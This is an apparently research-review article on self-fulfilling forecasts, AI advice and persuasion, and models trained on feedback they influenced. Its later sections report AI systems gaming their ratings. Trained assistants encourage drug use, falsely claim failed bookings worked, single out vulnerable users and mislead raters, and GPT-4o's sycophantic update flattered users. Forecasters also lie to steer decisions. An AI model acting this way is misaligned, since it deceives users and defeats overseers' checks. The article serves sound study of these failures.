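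Vanessa Kosoy's comment on Maxwell's post shows how a learner can drift towards one outcome without having any goal. Each round ends in A or B. If the forecast is A, A happens 99% of the time. If the forecast is B, B always happens. The learner assumes A has a fixed frequency, estimates it from past rounds, and draws each forecast at random according to its estimate. When it forecasts A with probability p, A happens with probability 0.99p, so A always occurs slightly less often than it estimated. If the learner starts at one half and retrains on a large batch of new data each round, the share of As falls to about 18% after 100 rounds of retraining and eventually to zero.

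The learner ends up forecasting B and is always right. If A means that a bank survives and B that it fails, banks end up failing because forecasts of failure come true slightly more often than forecasts of survival. This can happen even if nobody designed the learner to prefer failure and it doesn't represent its own influence. A fixed point can therefore be bad without any hostile optimization, though this example doesn't show how often real forecasts behave this way.

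### Prophecies without a self-model

A month after his first post, Maxwell described ways his own forecasting machine could go wrong. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* gives three ways the machine could reach a fixed point without recognizing itself.

An oracle can arrive at self-consistent forecasts if it believes that some predictor is always right. It might forecast by drafting a story of the future and revising it until it is plausible. Suppose the story includes an important person who consults the trusted predictor and acts on its answer. If the answer turns out wrong in the draft, the story is implausible, so the oracle changes the answer. The person then acts differently, which changes the ending, and the answer needs another revision. The revisions stop when the answer and the ending agree, which makes the answer a fixed point. The trusted predictor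 could be the oracle itself or an unrelated machine. Maxwell later conceded that this process might get stuck before finding a fixed point, but he expected a good search to find one because consistent stories are among the most plausible.

An oracle can also approach a self-consistent forecast by simulating itself. To forecast its own next forecast, it has to simulate itself, and the simulated oracle has to do the same, until some copy runs out of computing power and gives no useful answer. The copy above it forecasts what happens after that failure, the next copy forecasts what happens after people hear that forecast, and so on. If the event happens with frequency 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p, and the failed copy's answer counts as zero, the copies above it produce 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, approaching the self-consistent forecast of 0.4. Retraining would go through the same steps over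 months of deployment, but here they all happen within a single forecast.

The third route is repeated use. People ask the same question several times, and the oracle's data for each new answer include its previous answer and the public's reaction to it. The answers keep changing until one of them comes true. Two oracles with no information about themselves can produce the same result if each receives the other's forecasts.

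As a remedy, Maxwell suggests asking the oracle what will happen if everyone ignores its answer and those of any other powerful predictor. Someone who dislikes the result can then ask what would happen if they took a particular action. Armstrong had already proposed a way to train an oracle on the first kind of question, and Hudson later studied the second.

### Forecasting a world in which nobody reads the answer

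Armstrong's counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. On a small, randomly chosen share of occasions, a device hides the answer until the outcome is known, and developers train the oracle only on those occasions. Hidden answers can't influence the outcomes, so the oracle gains nothing from a forecast that would manipulate its readers. In the simulation described above, the device hid one forecast in ten, and the oracle quickly learned the right answer for those rounds without using the cheat.

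The oracle's answers need careful reading because they predict what will happen if nobody sees them. A forecast that 10,000 people will fall ill can be very useful, but it will look badly wrong if people see it and stay at home. Training is also slow, because an oracle that learns from one answer in ten needs 10,000 questions to get 1,000 usable results. Hudson and Treutlein identify two ways that forecasts can still influence outcomes. One is that people who badly want an answer the device has hidden can ask again in different words, and the outcome then reflects the second answer.

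Having several oracles also lets forecasts influence the outcomes used for scoring. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When one company's answer is hidden, people still read the other's. As a yes-or-no example, suppose an event happens 20% of the time if people see no forecast, and with frequency 0.2 + 0.5p if they see a forecast of p. A single counterfactual oracle should answer 20%. But with two, each should answer 0.2 plus half of the other's forecast, which is only possible if both answer 40%. A single ordinary oracle would reach the same fixed point by retraining, even though each counterfactual oracle ignores its own influence.

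Asking about a world that contains no oracles would avoid the leak, but Hudson and Treutlein know of no way to train for it, because no real events happen in such a world. The answers could also be of little use. Research done in a world without AI might still help with alignment, but a forecast about that world would be little help in working out how to delay a dangerous AI system in this one.

One proposal is to replace the oracle, in the imagined world, with a simple program that gives fixed probabilities. If the program always announces 50%, the oracle in the example should answer 45%. There is only one right answer, so the oracle doesn't search for a fixed point. But the designer has to choose the program, and the oracle's forecast describes a world in which people have heard a different forecast from the one they will actually hear.

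### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson studies the second kind of question, which asks for a forecast under each action the decision maker could take. A forecast affects the outcome by changing what the decision maker does, so a forecast that already assumes a particular action has no further effect. But a forecaster scored on accuracy has a reason to influence which action the decision maker picks.

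Hudson is responding to a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm and explains the problem with their example. A decision maker wants a project to succeed. Action 1 gives it a 50% chance and action 2 gives it 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes action 2 and the expected score is −0.56. The lie raises the expected score because the outcome is easier to predict when failure is more likely. Nobody will catch the lie because the decision maker never tries action 1, much as the clinic never saw how group B would have done with treatment. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the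 decision maker takes the best action.

Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters. Each one's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. For each action, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast. If both forecasters tell the lie about action 1, the decision maker takes action 2 and both score zero. If one of them told the truth instead, the decision maker would take action 1, and the honest forecaster would score 0.22 while the other scored −0.22. So the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Making the world more predictable no longer helps a forecaster, because it raises the other forecaster's accuracy too.

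Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the decision maker takes the action they most prefer and all the forecasts for that action are honest. In a toy environment, training models on the zero-sum score improved both their accuracy and the decision maker's results. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster than taking away the reward for it.

The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and it guarantees complete honesty only about the action taken. A stricter version guarantees honesty about every action by having the decision maker choose actions on which the forecasters disagree, but it relies even more heavily on their shared knowledge. The scheme also needs forecasters that can give different answers. Two copies of one model that always give the same answer will both score zero whatever they announce,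 so neither gains by being honest.

Unlike the scoring rules that Oesterheld and colleagues study, Hudson's scheme leads to the outcome that somebody prefers. The scores still measure only accuracy, but a decision maker compares the forecasts and chooses according to their own preference. This works when one person or institution controls the response. But thousands of people read a public forecast of a bank run, and each decides whether to withdraw their savings. Even if the forecast assumes a particular action by the bank's managers, it can still change what the depositors do.

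## Does AI advice that people follow make them better off?

Studies show that people readily follow personal advice from chatbots and like it, but there is much less evidence that it improves their lives. Many people can see whether a public forecast of a bank run comes true, whereas a chatbot's advice usually reaches one person, who acts on it and is often the only one to judge the result.

Following advice can create the evidence that seems to support it, in four steps:

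1. The advisor describes the user's situation.
2. The user acts on that description.
3. The action leads other people to behave in ways that fit the description.
4. The user reports that the advice was right.

### A hostile colleague

Suppose Mark forgets to invite his colleague Priya to a meeting. She tells a chatbot that he left her out, and it replies that he is hostile and that she should protect herself. Priya stops chatting with him and copies their manager into every email. Almost anything Mark does next will seem to support the advice.

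| What Priya sees | Why it seems to support the advice | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mark's replies become curt | He is hostile | He is reacting to her emails |
| Mark complains to their manager | He wants to undermine her | She involved the manager first |
| Mark avoids her | He doesn't want to work with her | She stopped talking to him |
| Mark is friendly | Standing up to him worked | He was never hostile |

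If the chatbot had said that Mark was forgetful and suggested that Priya have coffee with him, he would probably have been friendly, and that description would also have fitted the evidence. Like the two forecasts in the drought, each description matches the outcome it leads to, but one outcome is better for Priya.

She can also draw the wrong conclusion about Mark if she overlooks her own influence. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that he is hostile. If he is, he sends a curt reply 80% of the time however she treats him. If he isn't, he sends one 20% of the time normally and 70% of the time when she is cold to him. If she forgets that she has been cold, a curt reply raises her estimate from 30% to 63%. If she allows for it, her estimate rises only to 33%.

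Even if the estimate of Mark's character were perfect, Priya wouldn't know whether the advice helped. Mark might really be hostile, and being cold to him might still make her working life worse. She would need to know how things would have gone if she had acted differently. Researchers can estimate this for a group by randomly assigning people to different advisors and later measuring how those people are doing, without relying on whether they think the advice was right.

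### How strongly can a chatbot influence people?

The mechanism starts only if people accept what the advisor tells them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared recent AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with an AI increased donations by about 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

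The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from how much they wrote. When the researchers limited an AI to human speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of false claims also had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Priya may therefore have little chance of telling from the conversation alone that the chatbot is wrong about Mark.

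But Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among the people they could survey again, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The experiments did not test beliefs about colleagues, but Priya's belief about Mark might last longer than an opinion about a policy, because she sees him every day and her own behaviour keeps producing new evidence.

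The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade people, which chatbots don't normally do when asked for advice. The results show how much influence such systems can have, but not that this influence is harmful, since changing someone's mind about a policy or persuading them to give to charity may be good or bad.

### Following advice without a measured benefit

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) measured whether people followed a chatbot's advice and, separately, how they fared afterward. The trial, run mainly by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave 2,302 people a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies, though the chatbot sometimes gave them advice too. Two to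 three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice and answered questions about their mood and well-being.

| | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated its value than non-followers did, on a five-point scale | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Followers' extra gain in well-being score | 0.11 | 0.17 |

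Three quarters of people given personal advice followed it, and those who did said it helped more, and gained more in well-being, than those who did not. Advice from a chat about hobbies produced the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the personal advice worked. People who follow advice may be more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give the answers they think researchers want.

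Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting advantage from personal advice when they compared the two groups as a whole. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. About 6 to 8% of participants in each group had clinically meaningful increases in symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between the groups.

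The trial therefore found no measured benefit over a chat about hobbies, but it did not show harm. It had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation could have helped equally, although well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up. A general well-being score may also miss a specific benefit, such as a better way to manage back pain. The trial tested only one short conversation with one model, and a filter removed the few replies it flagged as potentially harmful.

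Giving the chatbot personal information slightly raised the share of people who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People whose chatbot had this information also scored slightly higher on well-being at follow-up, by 0.05, than people whose chatbot lacked it, but they did no better than the hobby group. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study with five sessions of advice, found that personalised chatbots had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their ability to handle problems.

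People also followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. More than 60% of participants acted on recommendations that the researchers' software classified as high-stakes. If such advice were bad, many people would have acted on it before finding out.

### Harm from flattering advice

There is more evidence of harm from sycophantic advice, which tells users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes. The Reddit community had judged the author of every post to be in the wrong, but the models took the author's side 51% of the time on average. (The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer ones may behave differently.)

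The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper with the same title).

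After the live conversation, people who had talked to the approving version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about half a point higher and were 0.6 points more willing to use it again. Effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

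The imagined disputes give the clearer evidence of harm, because outside judges had already found that the person was at fault. If people who are at fault are better off making amends, the approving reply made things worse. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people may not have owed an apology. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether relationships recovered. Neither version of the model was neutral, so disapproval may have made people more willing to apologise, rather than approval making them less willing.

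*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking sides. Compared with its users, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. This is evidence of a small harm to people's social lives, but it doesn't show that acting on the advice caused the harm.

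Another experiment in the paper suggests why people might not find out that advice was bad. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people were more likely to feel they had talked about their problem enough, and they expected that feeling understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort. If Priya doesn't discuss Mark with anyone else, she is less likely to hear that he often forgets to invite people to meetings.

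But in a study of 1,099 people by the same team, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did, or make them less able to see that person's point of view. Flattery may therefore make people more confident in their own position without making them think worse of others. This counts against the example of the hostile colleague, although Priya's chatbot did not only flatter her but also made a claim about Mark's motives.

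### What user approval misses

Chatbots make claims of this kind in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give a user false beliefs, or lead to judgements or actions that don't reflect the user's own values.

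Severe potential to create false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Disempowerment potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. The false beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt, and the chatbot most often contributed by agreeing with what the user already suspected. In some conversations, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended ending the relationship.

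Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm, not only the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted and acted on a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. In the second group, users who had sent messages written by the chatbot often regretted it and felt that the words were not their own. But most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, even though some had lost money or damaged their relationships.

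These cases are evidence of harm, but the study had no comparison group, so some users might have reached the same beliefs without a chatbot. The researchers also saw only what users wrote in a single conversation. They think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

The difference between the two groups explains why users' approval can be a poor guide to whether advice helped them. A user can report that a message was a mistake if she recognises it as one. If advice has changed how she interprets events, she may approve of it because of the harm it did. For example, Priya could lose a good working relationship with Mark and thank the chatbot for warning her about him.

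Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users choose which conversations to rate, so this may not hold for all conversations. But in the randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship.

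People may also choose flattery when they have tried the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Feeling understood is a real benefit, but it differs from getting good advice, so a rating that combines the two misleads a company that trains its chatbot on approval.

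### Trials in which people did better

In some trials, talking to a chatbot has helped people. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people think differently about the end of a relationship. Among the 173 participants who answered a questionnaire a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and by 7.26 points in the control group. This benefit of 2.58 points was modest but still detectable.

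Users could easily overestimate that benefit, because people in the control group improved by about three quarters as much as those who used the chatbot. If a user's distress fell by ten points, most of that drop would probably have happened anyway, but the user might reasonably credit the chatbot with all ten.

Other benefits have been smaller or not shown to last. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with students at several institutions, found very small improvements in loneliness and sense of belonging. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. The study did not establish whether the improvement lasts.

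In these studies, people reported how distressed, lonely or happy they were, rather than whether the chatbot had been right, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had done something else. That makes the studies better evidence about welfare than a thumbs-up. But this design doesn't explain why they found a benefit, because Luettgau and colleagues also used a control group and questionnaires about well-being. The breakup chatbot may have shown a benefit because it had a single purpose and the researchers measured that purpose directly, whereas GPT-4o gave advice on many kinds of problem and the researchers looked for an effect on overall well-being.

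The benefit also doesn't show that what the chatbot said was accurate. A new way of thinking about a breakup could ease someone's distress whether or not it is true, just as an overconfident forecast helped jobseekers find work in the earlier example. Self-reports measure distress reasonably well, because distress is largely how someone feels, but they are weaker evidence of whether a career decision was wise or a colleague is hostile.

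Tutoring allows a stricter test. If an AI tutor teaches a student the wrong way to solve an equation, the student may still find the explanation clear and rate the tutor highly. But a teacher who has never seen the tutor's explanations can set and mark an exam, and the student's confidence won't change which answers are correct. Priya has no such independent test, because what the chatbot told her about Mark partly affects how he treats her.

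## What happens when a model is trained on feedback it has influenced?

Companies train chatbots partly on their users' approval. If Priya gives a thumbs-up to the warning about Mark, her rating can teach the next version to give more warnings like it. A model's actions change what users believe or how they judge it, and their ratings then train the next model. The loop settles when further training on those ratings no longer changes the model. By then, users approve of the model by standards it has helped to form. Their approval is self-consistent in the same way as a forecast that comes true because people heard it.

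### A rating that the product changes

Suppose a company uses ratings out of ten to choose between two versions of a chatbot. People give version A a 7 before and after they use it. They would give version B a 4 by their original standards, but using B changes what they want from a chatbot, so they give it a 9.

| | Rating by original standards | Rating by changed standards |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 7 | 7 |
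| Version B | 4 | 9 |

The company tries each version on a separate group for a month and then asks for ratings. B wins 9 to 7, so the company releases it to everyone. Soon all its users have the changed standards. B still beats A by those standards, so retraining on the users' ratings keeps B in place, which makes B performatively stable.

A can be stable too. If the company releases A and asks its users only for a first impression of B, they give B a 4 and the company keeps A. The choice depends on when the company collects the ratings. Here, a month-long trial leads the company to choose the version that people would originally have rejected, even though a trial seems more careful than a first impression.

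The ratings don't show whether the change was bad for people. B might be a chatbot that flatters users until they find honest answers unpleasant, or one that teaches them to enjoy difficult poetry. Training on feedback selects B in both cases, so a rating of 9 is little help in telling them apart.

### Which standards could training aim at?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each action, and training looks for the behaviour with the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the user's cognitive state c, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change c. Over H steps, the total is

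R_c(a₁) + R_c(a₂) + … + R_c(a_H),

where a₁ to a_H are the actions. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which state c should score each action.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he doesn't want the system to show them to him even if he comes to believe them. But if the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, he will want to see them all the time, so no behaviour is best by both his original preferences and his changed ones.

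If each action is scored by Bob's state at that moment, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the total becomes positive at the third step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks have this kind of objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of standards and a change that cannot be undone. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period changes the user. In the chatbot example, the average is 9 after the change and 7 without it. If one session with B changes the user, B's total passes A's in the third session, by 22 to 21.

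Shortening the period over which a system optimizes only partly solves the problem. The system has less time to influence people and benefit from that influence, but it can also miss later harms. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that optimizes only for today's clicks will choose it, while one that also counts later clicks may not.

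Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to ten sessions with the chatbot, under two added assumptions: one session with B changes the user permanently, and having no chatbot scores 5 by either set of standards.

| Standards that score each session | Version chosen | Cost of the objective in general |
|---|---|---|
| The user's standards at that moment | B | Rewards influence that pays off over time |
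| The user's standards at the end | B | Rewards influence even in a single session |
| The user's standards at the start | A | Can lock in standards the user would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping the user to improve on them |
| The user's standards at that moment, with any influence on them forbidden | A | Forbids helpful influence and may leave little for the system to do |
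| The user's current standards, looking one session ahead | A | Rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires someone to justify the choice |
| All sets, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as no system | A, or a mixture with B in up to six sessions | May allow only doing nothing |

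Training a model on a person's initial preferences to remove the reward for influencing them can fail in two ways. Suppose Charlie has unhealthy patterns of thought and approves of them when a developer first learns his preferences. A therapy chatbot trained on those preferences will keep encouraging the patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. Updating the preferences periodically may not help, because by then the chatbot has reinforced his original preferences and Charlie may express them again.

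The objective can also lead a system to change the person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become a poet, and he hates the life. By his original standards, the assistant should keep him a poet, however miserable he is.

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a system to influence people only if the result scores at least as high as having no system under every set of standards they could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, it picks one whose score can't be raised under one set of standards without being lowered under another. In the chatbot example, this rules out using B in every session, which would total 40 under the original standards, compared with 50 for no chatbot. Six sessions with B and four with A would total 52, so the rule allows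 that mix, as well as A throughout. In Bob's case, it allows only doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution, but they are cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it, so the researchers think an AI system might reach similarly acceptable compromises.

Carroll and colleagues' analysis also applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model to get better ratings. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so RLHF resembles scoring by the final standards, which rewards a model for persuading the rater by any means that works.

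### Does training find the reward for influence?

A reward for influencing people matters only if training produces a model whose behavior earns it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reported an early experiment on whether learning systems exploit their ability to change their own data.

In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. With ordinary gradient descent, the learner kept guessing close to zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often settled on guessing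 above 0.5 for the second number, although the measure of accuracy hadn't changed. This supports Lukas Finnveden's argument about the Predict-O-Matic, that keeping whatever works favours models that exploit their own influence.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which each recommendation changed readers' interests and affected which readers stayed. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience. A recommender can thus become more accurate by losing the readers it predicts poorly.

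The researchers built the drift into this simulation, so it shows that a training method can increase such drift, but not how often real services cause it. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem with the random numbers, but it didn't work in the news service.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

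In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an AI assistant on feedback about its own replies. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each of four settings, the researchers trained the assistant on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

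| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire the user already had | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that a booking had worked, when it had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
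| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy and politics settings, users already wanted the harmful reply, so their ratings were a poor guide from the start. The booking and advice settings are closer to the chatbot example, because the users' ratings reflected a change the assistant had caused. It gave users a false belief in the booking setting and changed what they did in the advice setting. However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because they wrote the simulation so that people who took the risk enjoyed it.

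Most real users of a therapy chatbot probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers changed the therapy experiment so that only a minority of users did. Even when these were 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged them to take drugs, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If the assistant harmed all of these users and nobody else, a developer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

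Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. Sycophancy and toxicity scores often barely changed after training, and in the 2% experiment they were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data in some runs, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. A developer would have seen satisfied users and a model that seemed safer.

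The researchers also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had worked. But the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter rarely flagged this subtler behaviour as harmful.

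When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its answers, but it suggests that a developer can't find out whether a model's advice is good for people by asking the model.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the results show what a model can learn from flawed ratings, not how flawed real ratings are. Evidence from real conversations is more limited, but the thumbs-up ratings that Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied suggest that real ratings have similar flaws.

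### Do human raters fall for it?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the same effect in real people. They hired 35 people to check answers about long texts and ten students to check computer programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from general preferences between chatbots and another on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar answers.

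| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs that people approved, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy. After RLHF, the models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

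Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then checked the code and found serious bugs. In the programming task, for example, about 35% of the prompts were cut short. They argue that the bugs left the model unable to learn to be right, so it is unsurprising that it learned to be persuasive. When they repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, using a newer model and making small corrections removed the misleading behaviour. When they also fixed the main bugs, the result reversed, and RLHF appeared to make the model much more accurate.

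They reran only one of the three experiments, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, also helped lead both the theoretical work on changing preferences and the experiments with simulated users. But the original study is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Williams and colleagues had cited it as a reason to believe their own results would carry over to real people, so that argument is weaker too.

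The bugs suggest that the problem is most likely when a task is too hard for the model and the rater can't check the answer. A model that can find the right answer can raise its ratings by giving it, but otherwise it can raise them only by persuading the rater. Bug-free code doesn't prevent this, because people also ask models questions that neither they nor the models can answer reliably.

### The GPT-4o update

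On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before launch, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the positive results.

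In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to change its training methods and system prompts, and to let more users test models and give direct feedback. After a longer review, it also decided to test for problems with model behaviour as it would for any safety risk, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports.

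The episode shows that a large company can train on approval, see approval rise and release a worse model. It is weaker evidence that the model changed its users' standards. Many users noticed the flattery within days and complained, which suggests they were still judging it by their old standards. Their complaints broke the feedback loop. If an update changed people's standards gradually, they might see nothing to complain about, and collecting direct feedback from more of them wouldn't reveal the problem.

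### Engagement and stated preferences

Social media companies have spent much longer training their ranking systems on engagement feedback, such as clicks, likes and shares. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training gives people what they say they want. They asked Twitter users about posts the platform's ranking had chosen for them, and about the posts they would have seen if the newest had come first.

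The ranking showed people more angry posts and more posts hostile to their political opponents, and people said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. They did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose, but a company that looked only at engagement would have concluded that they did.

The study compared two kinds of feedback at one point in time, so it doesn't show that the ranking had changed what people wanted. Ranking posts by what people said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts that agreed with their politics. If reading such posts makes people want more of them, training on stated preferences also creates a feedback loop.

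### Training on model-generated text

A language model can also influence its successors without anyone rating its output, because people publish text it has written and developers collect that text to train new models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare content first and eventually produce text that bears little resemblance to the original data, an effect the paper calls model collapse.

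Chance alone can cause the first losses of rare information. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model is trained on 1,000 sentences generated by the last one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. A model that only reproduces what is in its training data will then never mention it, and neither will any model trained on its output.

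Developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original human data and adding each round's generated data to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors stay limited under this approach but keep growing if each round's generated data replaces the earlier data.

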